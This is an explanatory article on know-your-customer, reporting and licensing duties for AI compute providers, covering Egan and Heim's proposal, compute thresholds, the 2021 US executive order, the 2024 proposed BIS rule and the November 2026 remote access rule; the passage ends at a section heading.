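# Know-your-customer and reporting duties for cloud and data-center operators

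## What are customer-identification and reporting duties for computing providers?

Customer-identification and reporting duties are legal requirements on companies that supply computing power, especially for training and running artificial intelligence. They may require a company to identify its customers, report very large computations to a government, refuse certain customers unless it has a licence to serve them, or register its data center. Some of these duties are in force, but several of the best known were proposed and never adopted.

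Businesses use know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to establish who their customers are and what risk they pose, and American banks must do so under anti-money-laundering law. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending the practice from banking to compute providers, the companies that supply others with computing power. A corporate customer's file would contain proof of incorporation, a registered address, the directors' names, and the birth date, nationality and home address of every beneficial owner. A beneficial owner is whoever ultimately owns or controls the customer. The US Treasury definition they cite covers anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would check the file against government registries.

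When Egan and Heim wrote, no US cloud company had to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips. No general federal rule has since changed this for chips inside the United States, but a November 2026 rule has changed it considerably for chips in data centers abroad.

### Who supplies AI computing, and to whom

Training a leading AI model takes thousands to tens of thousands of specialised chips, and answering users' requests afterwards also takes large numbers. Developers often rent this computing power because of the upfront cost of building data centers, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of compute providers as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. They usually rent it as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer hires processors, storage and networks over the internet and chooses the software that runs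 on them.

An identification duty normally applies to the company that has the contract with the user. A different company may own the chips and may not know who the user is.

Some developers run their own clusters, so there is no contract and no customer to identify. Meta was the standard example in 2024. *Governing Through the Cloud* still counts this in-house supply as compute provision, so that a large technology company could not avoid a rule by labelling its usage internal.

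Hyperscalers are very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They contract directly with a wide range of customers, few of whom do work close to frontier AI. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, often to a handful of big customers on long contracts. Some of those customers are hyperscalers, including Microsoft, which has rented heavily from CoreWeave. If Microsoft resells that capacity, the end user's contract is with Microsoft, and CoreWeave has no dealings with the end user.

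In colocation, the data center company rents out space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. The company knows its tenant, but if the tenant is itself a cloud provider, the company has no contract with the tenant's customers and may know little about them beyond how much electricity the servers use.

A reseller buys cloud capacity and sells it on under its own customer relationship. The end user's name is in the reseller's files, while the cloud company's records show only the reseller. That is presumably why the US proposal of January 2024 on cloud customers took in foreign resellers as well as the US cloud companies themselves, as Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) explains. (The Bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls.)

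Access to a model through an application programming interface (API) is a different product from rented chips. The customer sends text to a finished model and gets an answer back, without choosing what the chips run. The contract is with the model's developer, or with a cloud company that hosts the model for the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* excludes these services from its definition of compute provision. A rule that covers only rented chips could therefore miss a customer who wants to use a strong model but not train one.

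These arrangements can be layered. A start-up might rent chips from a reseller, which bought the capacity from a neocloud, whose servers are in a colocation building. Three suppliers then support one training run, but only the reseller has a contract naming the start-up. A law that puts a duty on "the provider" needs to specify which of the three it covers.

### Four duties that often go by one name

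Public discussion tends to call everything in this field KYC. There are really four duties, and they can fall on different companies.

A customer-identification duty requires a company to collect and check its customers' identity details. For example, under a licensing policy that the US government published in the Federal Register in January 2026, one condition for exporting certain AI chips to China is that the final recipient screen its users through "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

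A duty to report obliges someone to tell the government about an activity without being asked. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks once a model meets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Act uses "provider" to mean the model's developer, so the company that rented out the chips has no part in this notification.

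Reporting requires more of a company than record keeping does. *Governing Through the Cloud* distinguishes the two and argues that, in many cases, compute providers should keep information to themselves and hand it over only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. It allows that reports could be mandatory in some cases, such as a large training run.

The remote access rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), created a duty to refuse certain customers or get a licence first. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will supply a significant volume of computing to a company with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. From 2009 until this rule, BIS held that supplying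 computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Complying with this duty requires identifying customers, because an operator that does not know its customer's ultimate parent company cannot tell whether it needs a licence. BIS therefore expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners.

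A duty to register a facility applies to the building and its machines, so it can cover an in-house cluster that has no customers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came close to creating such a duty. It required companies with a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power to the Commerce Department. This was a reporting requirement, but it would have produced a federal list of the biggest AI facilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives the order's two reporting thresholds as 10²⁶ operations for training a model and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for a data center. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

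### Two measures of computing power

Most of these rules need a threshold so that providers don't have to keep a file on every customer who rents one processor for an afternoon. Lawmakers have used two measures, the total amount of computation and the maximum rate of computation.

The total is the number of training operations, meaning all the individual arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into producing a model:

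training operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates it at around 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. Chips run below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for memory and the network.

In a summary of estimation methods on the Alignment Forum, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give both this formula and another that multiplies the number of connections in the model by the number of training examples, the number of passes through them, and six. The six comes from two operations per connection in the forward pass through the model, tripled to include the backward pass, in which the model learns. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces two of the European Commission's worked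 examples, which appear to use one method each. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text comes to 7.5 × 10²² operations, which is six times the product of those two figures. For another model, which took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission gives 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Given the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, this implies a utilisation of about 49 percent, near the top of Epoch AI's range.

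Only the developer can be sure of the parameter and token counts. The compute provider knows the number of chips and hours because it bills by the chip-hour, as Egan and Heim point out, but its bill does not record utilisation. For the same 370,000 chip-hours, Epoch AI's utilisation range gives 4.0 to 6.6 × 10²³ operations. The difference matters mainly for customers close to a threshold.

The rate is total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of chip power:

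TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. The official definition, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is written slightly differently, as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip performs per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets conventionally count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS equals the speed that the manufacturer advertises.

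Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800, the level at which the 2023 controls covered a data-center chip on TPP alone. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest is used. The score excludes manufacturers' faster figures for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. The formula for training operations doesn't correct for bit length, so the same chip can perform twice as many operations in a day at 8 bits as at 16.

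An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824 (989 × 16). The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses that figure as its unit of computing capacity. The remote access rule's threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips.

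At 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s, the threshold in the remote access rule, would need about 386 days to reach the EU's 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ in Biden's order. The order's threshold for data centers is equivalent to roughly 101,000 H100s, about 133 times as many. The new rule therefore applies even to clusters much smaller than anyone would choose for training a frontier model from scratch. BIS is also concerned about running advanced models, which may require a much smaller cluster than training them.

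### The main US instruments

BIS issued both the 2024 proposal and the remote access rule, but the rule did not finalize the proposal. The 2024 proposal would require US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to keep a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a written procedure for establishing who their customers are. The remote access rule is an export control, and its licence requirement applies to advanced chips that leave the United States or that, once abroad, change hands or are put to a different use. A company that rents out chips in Virginia, for example, still has no federal duty to run a CIP.

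| Instrument | Duty | Who bears it, or would | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | Identify: tells the Commerce Department to propose KYC rules for IaaS | Commerce first, then IaaS providers under a final rule | In force, but with no final rule under it |
| BIS proposal on IaaS customers (January 2024) | Identify customers; report large AI training runs by foreign customers | US IaaS providers and their foreign resellers | Still a proposal |
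| Federal training-run reporting (Executive Order 14110, October 2023) | Report very large training runs and computing clusters | AI developers and cluster owners | No duty in force; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California bill, 2024) | Identify customers who rent enough computing to train a very large model | Operators of large computing clusters | Dead; the governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
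| Remote Access Security Act (RASA) | License: would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items | Companies that offer such access, if BIS uses the power | Passed the House in January 2026; not law |
| Remote access rule (BIS, November 2026) | License: advanced chips for data centers that supply significant computing to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5 | Chip exporters; owners and operators of data centers abroad | In force since 19 November 2026; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

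## Why place a checkpoint at the companies that supply computing power?

Several of these instruments put duties on the supplier of computing power, although the customer trains or uses the model. Microsoft had already called for customer checks on AI computing when Egan and Heim worked out the case for them in 2023. Their argument depends on facts about how companies build advanced AI, and some of those facts have changed.

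### The 2023 argument

Training a model with more computing power typically makes it more capable. Egan and Heim wrote that the amount developers used for training had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, far outpacing the fall in chip prices. Most developers rented computing power, mainly from American cloud companies. The US government could therefore ask a small number of companies within its jurisdiction who was building the most capable models.

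Companies that supply computing power already bill by the chip-hour, so they can apply a usage threshold without looking at a customer's code or data. They can also cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip once it has gone abroad. For this reason Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would make American companies lose market share and push China towards its own suppliers. They preferred to require licences only for large amounts of computing sold to organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. The remote access rule of November 2026 depends on where a company is headquartered, so it covers many more customers than their proposal would.

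A developer that wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team in advance, so the provider learns about the project before training starts. Other customers might reach the computing threshold gradually. For them, Egan and Heim suggested that providers send warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks. They expected few such cases, because most customers would be far below or far above the threshold. Providers would also report "high-risk" customers to the government, such as a company with unclear funding or one that asked for significantly more computing than the current leading models had needed.

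Egan and Heim made four recommendations to the US government:

1. Set a threshold together with industry, and review it regularly.
2. Give providers clear rules on what to check, record and report.
3. Create a unit in the Commerce Department that can run and enforce the scheme.
4. Persuade other countries to adopt matching rules, since customers could otherwise move to less strict ones.

The proposal set the initial threshold at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the scheme would have covered only a few models. The government would lower the threshold if better algorithms let developers do more with less computation, and could raise it if society became better at managing the effects of AI.

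### Why computing power and not data or algorithms

A few months later, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a more general argument for regulating AI through computing power. They credited it with four properties:

- **Detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.
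- **Quantifiable.** A regulator can count chips and look up their speed, but has no comparable measure of researchers' talent.
- **Concentrated in supply.** One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML produces.

The same paper explains why rules on the use of finished models would not be enough. A regulator would struggle to find every copy of a model, because a single copy may need only a few dozen chips to run and thieves can steal a model that its developer never released. Training takes far more computing in one place and is much easier to notice.

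But a government can't tell from a large building full of chips who is using them or what for. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it would need information from the data center's owner, which a customer check could provide. Heim and Egan also co-wrote this paper, so it shouldn't count as independent support for their proposal.

Concentration in chip-making is a better argument for export controls on chips than for checks on cloud customers. The cloud market is less concentrated, though Amazon, Microsoft and Google together still take 62 percent of its revenue, according to figures in Asad Ramzanali's essay *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Issues in Science and Technology, Winter 2026). Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated since Egan and Heim wrote. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the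 end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

This leaves a customer with many other places to get computing power. Companies had sold chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the five biggest owners have 71 percent, everyone else has the equivalent of about 5.8 million, more than three times what OpenAI was using.

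### Developers that own their chips

Customer checks cover only developers that get computing power from another company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025 and describes where they get it.

| Developer | Computing power, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
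| OpenAI | 1.74 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Parent company, with some rented since late 2025 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | Its own data centers |

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together had about 52 percent of this total, which a rule about customers alone would have missed. The estimates are rough, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. Egan and Heim recognized this gap and suggested that the scheme might eventually cover in-house computing, but they thought this would probably require a new executive order.

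The division between renters and owners is also unstable. In 2026 SpaceX began renting some of its capacity to two AI competitors, Anthropic and Google, which made it a compute provider as well as a developer. Anthropic took all of one data center, Colossus 1. A customer check would apply to that contract, but it would reveal little because Anthropic's identity is already well known. For such a customer, it is more useful to know how much computing it buys.

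Identification is more useful for customers that regulators don't already know about. Epoch AI thinks the five developers in the table probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest goes to ordinary purposes such as recommending posts and advertisements, but an unknown company with an ambitious training project would also be using some of it.

### Thresholds based on training

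Colossus 1 also shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated. It has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, a data center of that size could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in about 23 hours. The warning that Egan and Heim proposed, at 80 percent of the threshold, would arrive less than five hours before the threshold was reached. Cutting the customer off once the model is trained would achieve little, because the customer can copy the model's files and run them elsewhere. With clusters this large, the provider has to check the customer before signing the contract.

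Regular review of the threshold helps, but moving it in either direction has a drawback. As chips become cheaper, more customers cross any fixed threshold. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model takes fewer operations to train, which is a reason to lower the threshold and bring in still more customers. If the government raises the threshold to keep the number of customers manageable, it will miss some of the models it was worried about. Egan and Heim expected compliance to be cheap because few customers would be near the threshold, but that may not last.

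Developers can also get more out of a model without a larger training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists several ways to do so, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and spending more computation on each answer, for instance by having the model make many attempts at a problem or reason for longer before it replies. In the paper's hypothetical example, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, also lets a developer pass on much of the larger model's ability without repeating the original training.

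Answering users' requests (inference) already takes a large share of AI computing. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) puts the ratio of training to inference at about 1 to 4. Epoch AI estimates that inference took roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, and research and training took the other half. It also estimates that most of OpenAI's research and training computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, the final runs that a training threshold measures took less than a quarter of the company's computing.

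A provider that counts chip-hours avoids part of this problem, because it charges for them whether the customer is training a model or running one. But a company with a popular chatbot could then cross the threshold without training anything. Egan and Heim left inference outside their proposal. Ansari thinks that customer checks could extend to it, since the same companies often host both training and inference, but the checks would have to cover huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of a few big contracts. They would not reach a compressed model run on a home computer. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own.

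Some dangerous work needs very little computing. Egan and Heim acknowledged that this was already true of training some specialised models that raised concerns about biochemical weapons. A reporting threshold low enough to catch these models would overwhelm the government with reports about harmless customers, so they left such models to other safeguards.

### The case for checks without a training threshold

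Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, supports customer identification for somewhat different reasons. In an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Ramzanali argues that anonymous access to large-scale computing can help people carry out cyberattacks as well as unauthorised AI training. Identification is the fifth of six measures in the essay, several of which are about competition. The most drastic would make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses.

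In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) had already recommended that Congress tell BIS to finalize the 2024 proposal on cloud customers, but without the requirement to report large AI training runs. Civil-society groups had argued that this requirement did not reflect proven risks and would be hard to administer. Dropping it avoids the difficulties with training thresholds, but also gives up the early warning about powerful new models, which was a large part of what Egan and Heim wanted.

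A visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied to the essay in the magazine's spring issue. The reply, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, agrees with Ramzanali that providers should identify their customers and calls for them to share the results with the government. Its main example is Shenzhen University, which used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services although the United States had banned their direct sale to China. This became known only because Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents.

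The case is good evidence that the government lacked information, but weaker evidence that identifying the user would have stopped anything, since BIS did not then treat renting out computing power as an export. Even if Amazon had known exactly who the user was, it would have had no export-control duty to refuse. The fellow in effect accepts this by pairing customer checks with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict such access. According to the reply, providers probably collect some customer information already, particularly from their largest customers, but a legal duty would require them to check it to a common standard and pass it on.

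### What a provider adds to the developer's own duties

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Fist and colleagues, proposes provider checks as a complement to rules for developers. The paper argues that requiring developers to report their own training runs, as the EU does, relies on companies to describe themselves accurately when they have growing incentives not to. A provider has its own records, which can help investigators after an incident, and it can withdraw computing power from a developer that breaks the rules. It may also know about a developer that has never reported to any regulator.

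A provider's records are a fairly crude test of whether a developer is telling the truth. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. Egan and Heim note that all of development can use two to four times as much computation as the final run. An honest developer's bills could therefore show 1.6 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. The provider could expose a developer that had understated its training computation twentyfold, but probably not one that had understated it by half.

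When the provider and the developer are the same company, there is no second source of information. Extending the duties to in-house computing would only make the company report on itself again.

Even where the cloud provider and the developer are separate companies, the provider may have invested in the developer. Ramzanali notes that Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have significant stakes in Anthropic. Ramzanali raises these ties as a problem for competition, but they also matter for enforcement, because a cloud company that reported or cut off one of these developers would be acting against its own investment and losing a very large customer.

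## What did the 2021 US order and the 2024 proposed rule ask of cloud providers?

The US government first planned identity checks on cloud customers because of hackers, well before Egan and Heim proposed them for AI developers. Foreign attackers were renting American servers for short periods, using them to spy or steal data, then wiping the evidence and renting new ones. Trump (2021) wrote in *Executive Order 13984* that this made it "extremely difficult" for officials to obtain records through legal process before the attackers had moved on. Attackers who rented through foreign resellers were even harder to identify, because the resellers might not have recorded their names.

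Trump signed the order on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules within 180 days but put no duty on cloud companies itself. The order alone therefore could not close the "longstanding, critical, security loophole" that his national security adviser, O'Brien (2021), announced it closed. Almost six years later, the department appears not to have issued a final rule.

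### The order and the first round of comments

The rules were to set minimum standards for verifying any foreign person who opened or kept an account with a US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Providers would have to record the customer's name, address and national identification number, the means and source of payment, and an email address and phone number. They would also have to log the internet protocol (IP) addresses the customer used to reach the account, and the date and time of each visit. An IP address identifies a connection to the internet, so the log might help investigators even if the name on the account was false.

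President Biden quickly reversed many of Trump's last-minute orders but kept this one after several large cyberattacks, according to Nextgov's *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021). Some observers thought resellers had played a part in one of those attacks, on Microsoft's Office 365.

The Department of Commerce missed the 180-day deadline. In September 2021 it published an advance notice, a preliminary step in which an agency asks the public questions before drafting a rule. In the notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), Commerce asked, among other things, whether providers could check foreigners without checking everyone, and whether they knew who was using the capacity they sold through resellers. It also asked whether it should set up a system for reporting suspicious account activity.

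The twenty-one comments received showed that providers had no standard set of customer data, though most asked for an email address and a payment method. Most commenters who discussed cost expected a considerable burden. Several asked for flexible, risk-based rules, and some opposed any exemptions.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote one of the most critical responses, *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021). ITIF pointed out that a foreign customer could avoid a foreigners-only check by claiming to be American, so providers would have to ask Americans for proof as well. It also expected that the attackers the government most wanted to find would get around the checks with stolen payment details, shell companies or verified accounts bought on the black market. ITIF wanted Biden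 to rescind the order and rely on voluntary information sharing.

ITIF was right about the first point, and Commerce later accepted it in substance. The point about evasion is harder to judge. A determined attacker can buy a false identity, but doing so takes time and money, and the order targeted people who replaced their servers quickly and cheaply. Neither ITIF nor Commerce had figures on how many attackers a check would stop or slow down.

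ITIF also argued that Commerce didn't need new powers to bar customers, because export controls already let it restrict which countries and companies could receive cloud services. That is hard to reconcile with the government's position at the time that supplying computing power over a network was not an export.

The project then made little public progress for more than two years. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy backed the order, and the strategy's implementation plan, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, committed Commerce to publishing a proposal. Commerce published it on 29 January 2024, about two and a half years late.

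### Who would have to check whom

The 2024 proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, defines a "provider" as any US person that offers infrastructure as a service. The definition includes American resellers, which could adopt the identification program of the company whose capacity they resell. It excludes the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, as several comments had requested.

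Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. It had a fair idea of the number of large providers but was very unsure how many companies resold cloud services. The upper figure therefore includes all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

The definition of the product covers free trials, small virtual servers, whole rented machines, proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, but not domain name registration. The product must either belong to a US person or operate on US territory, so an American company's servers in Ireland would count. There is no minimum amount of computing. Egan and Heim wanted to check only the few customers who could train a leading AI model, whereas this proposal would cover a foreigner renting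 one cheap server, because that is enough for an attack.

A foreign customer is any customer who is not a US person. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under US law, and anyone located in the United States, such as a French student in Boston.

Commerce also wanted providers to verify the individual beneficial owners of companies, using the same test Egan and Heim had cited, 25 percent ownership or substantial control. If a founder in Berlin owned 30 percent of a Delaware company, the provider would have to verify that founder. Five foreign investors with 20 percent each would fall below the ownership threshold, though one might still have substantial control.

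This test works better for small companies than for large ones. A Delaware subsidiary of a widely held Chinese corporation is itself a US person, and there may be no individual who owns a quarter of it. The provider would then have to verify someone only if a person abroad had substantial control. The November 2026 remote access rule could cover such a subsidiary because its coverage also depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, as Morrison Foerster explains.

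### What the provider would collect, check and keep

Each provider would need a written Customer Identification Program (CIP) suited to its size, products and risks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to obtain:

- the customer's full legal or business name;
- a street address and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- for a company, the country whose law it is organized under and the names of its beneficial owners;
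- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and a telephone number.

The provider would also record IP addresses, as the order required. After public comment, Commerce dropped the order's requirement to collect national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

The proposal is inconsistent about American customers. Its introduction would have providers collect the minimum data from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones. The draft regulation specifies that minimum only for foreign customers and foreign owners. For everyone else, it requires enough information to establish that they are US persons, with "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be one. Either way, a provider would have to ask every new customer some questions, as ITIF had predicted.

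Verifying a customer's name is harder than collecting it. The provider must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It may examine documents, use other methods such as checking details against a database, or do both. Commerce did not list acceptable documents or prescribe a method.

If the provider can't verify someone, its program must state when it will refuse, restrict, monitor, or close the account. It must also offer some form of redress to legitimate customers who fail the check. The draft requires verification before an account opens, yet it also tells providers to set terms for customers who use an account while verification continues. Commerce asked for comments on whether to allow this early access. If it is allowed, a check that takes a week would do little to hinder an attacker who needs a server for two days.

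Providers would have to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, a period Commerce chose to give investigators time to request them. Only staff who needed the records could see them, and the provider would have to protect them, for instance with encryption. The program would also need a procedure for periodically checking that customers' information was still accurate, and customers would have to report new beneficial owners.

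### Foreign resellers and the annual certificate

Commerce has limited reach over resellers in other countries, so it proposed to regulate them through their US providers. A US provider could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own identification program meeting nearly the same standards. If Commerce asked for a copy of that program, the provider would have ten days to supply it. If the provider learned that a reseller wasn't following the program or wasn't making good-faith efforts to prevent cyberattacks, it would have to act. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

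The reseller would keep the customer files. The identification provisions do not require it to routinely send its customers' names to the American company. Investigators would be more likely to find that a record existed, but they might still need a foreign court or a cooperative reseller to get it.

Each provider would certify to Commerce once a year that it had reviewed and updated its program, and it would submit the same form for each foreign reseller. The form would cover the provider's number of customers, its foreign resellers, and the tools it uses to verify customers and to detect malicious activity and large AI training runs. For foreign accounts without a verified identity, the provider would report how many there are, when it opened each one, how it plans to verify the customer, and when it will cut off access if verification fails.

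Commerce could follow up with a compliance assessment or request an audit. A new provider would have to file its certificate before serving its first foreign customer. Existing providers would probably have had a year from the final rule to comply.

### An exemption for providers that watch for abuse

A provider could avoid most of these requirements by persuading Commerce that it already deterred abuse well. It would need an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, a written system for detecting and responding to "red flags" such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or a warning from the police. The company's board or a senior manager would have to approve the program. Commerce would consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence before granting an exemption, and could revoke one at any time.

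Two of the factors it would consider are nominally voluntary: cooperating with law enforcement by providing forensic information, and belonging to an industry consortium that shares threat data in a way that protects privacy. A company that declined either one could still apply, but presumably with a weaker case.

The exemption partly addresses ITIF's argument about false identities. An attacker may be able to sign up with a stolen passport, but the passport won't hide a server that is scanning thousands of networks for weaknesses. The drawback is that the provider must monitor its customers more closely, which some customers will dislike even more than showing a passport. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition, an internet infrastructure trade group, asked Commerce for clearer guidance on how to qualify for the exemption.

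An exempt provider would still have to report large AI training runs. It might therefore have no federal duty to verify a start-up's identity at sign-up, but have to report the start-up's name, address and owners if the start-up trained a large enough model.

### Commerce's power to bar customers

Identifying customers would help investigators after an attack. To prevent attacks, Trump's order also created two "special measures" that Commerce could use to prohibit accounts or attach conditions to them.

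One measure applies to a whole foreign jurisdiction, if a significant number of people there use American IaaS for cyberattacks or supply it to attackers. It could affect every customer in the country, including innocent ones. The other measure applies to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before using either, Commerce would have to consult other departments and consider the damage to American providers and to legitimate business. For a jurisdiction, it would also consider whether the country had a legal assistance treaty with the United States, which affects whether investigators can get records there.

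A measure would last up to 365 days unless Commerce extended it. The proposal is unclear about when a measure would begin. In its introduction, a determination takes effect 30 days after publication, but in the draft regulation, the measure applies as soon as the Secretary of Commerce issues the determination.

Commerce could use either special measure against a foreign company only where cyberattacks were involved, not merely because the company was Chinese or had trained a powerful model. It cannot use them yet, because the order bars special measures until 180 days after the final identification rules are issued.

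### The AI training report

In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. Commerce added this requirement to the identification rule it was already drafting, so one proposal covers both two-day server rentals and months-long training runs.

The provider must report a "covered transaction", which is one by or for a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of such a model. It doesn't have to refuse the customer or wait for permission. Providers don't have to report training by American developers, however large the model.

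Bureau of Industry and Security gives four examples of covered transactions:

1. A foreign company signs an agreement to train a large enough model on a US provider's computers.
2. A US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, having reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.
3. A US company trains a model for a foreign client. The plan is below the technical conditions at first, but changes during training bring it above them.
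4. A US company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment in someone else's data center. The company doing the training must report, and the building's owner need not.

The last example settles which company in a layered arrangement has the duty, at least for colocation. The second would matter to the large cloud companies that invest in AI developers, because that kind of deal with a foreign developer would be reportable even if nobody paid cash for the computing.

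#### What a provider "knows"

A provider has to report when it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. Commerce borrowed the definition from export-control law, where knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The government can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so a provider can't avoid the duty by telling its sales staff not to ask why a customer wants 10,000 chips.

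But it is much less clear whether the chips alone would be enough, because a foreign customer might rent the same number to run a popular chatbot. Commerce asked for suggestions on which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a customer was training a covered model. Until it decided, cautious providers would probably have reported too much and others very little.

#### Which models

The proposal covers two groups of models and sets no computing threshold for either. The first is the "dual-use foundation model" as defined in Biden's order, a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is trained on broad data, is useful in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The second is models with other "technical parameters of concern". A model in either group must also be able to aid or automate some part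 of a cyberattack. The examples range from finding software vulnerabilities to social engineering and disinformation.

Nearly any strong language model could do at least one of these things, so the description excludes little. Commerce planned to narrow it mainly through technical conditions, which it would publish separately and update as the technology changed. These might include the amount of computing used in pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from broad data. Commerce planned to issue the conditions as interpretive rules, which agencies can normally change without another round of public comment. That would have let it keep up with cheaper chips and better algorithms, but companies were commenting on the proposed duty without knowing how many of their customers it would apply to.

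"Training" is also defined broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so it includes fine-tuning an existing model. Whether a fine-tuning run was reportable would depend on the technical conditions.

#### Contents and deadlines

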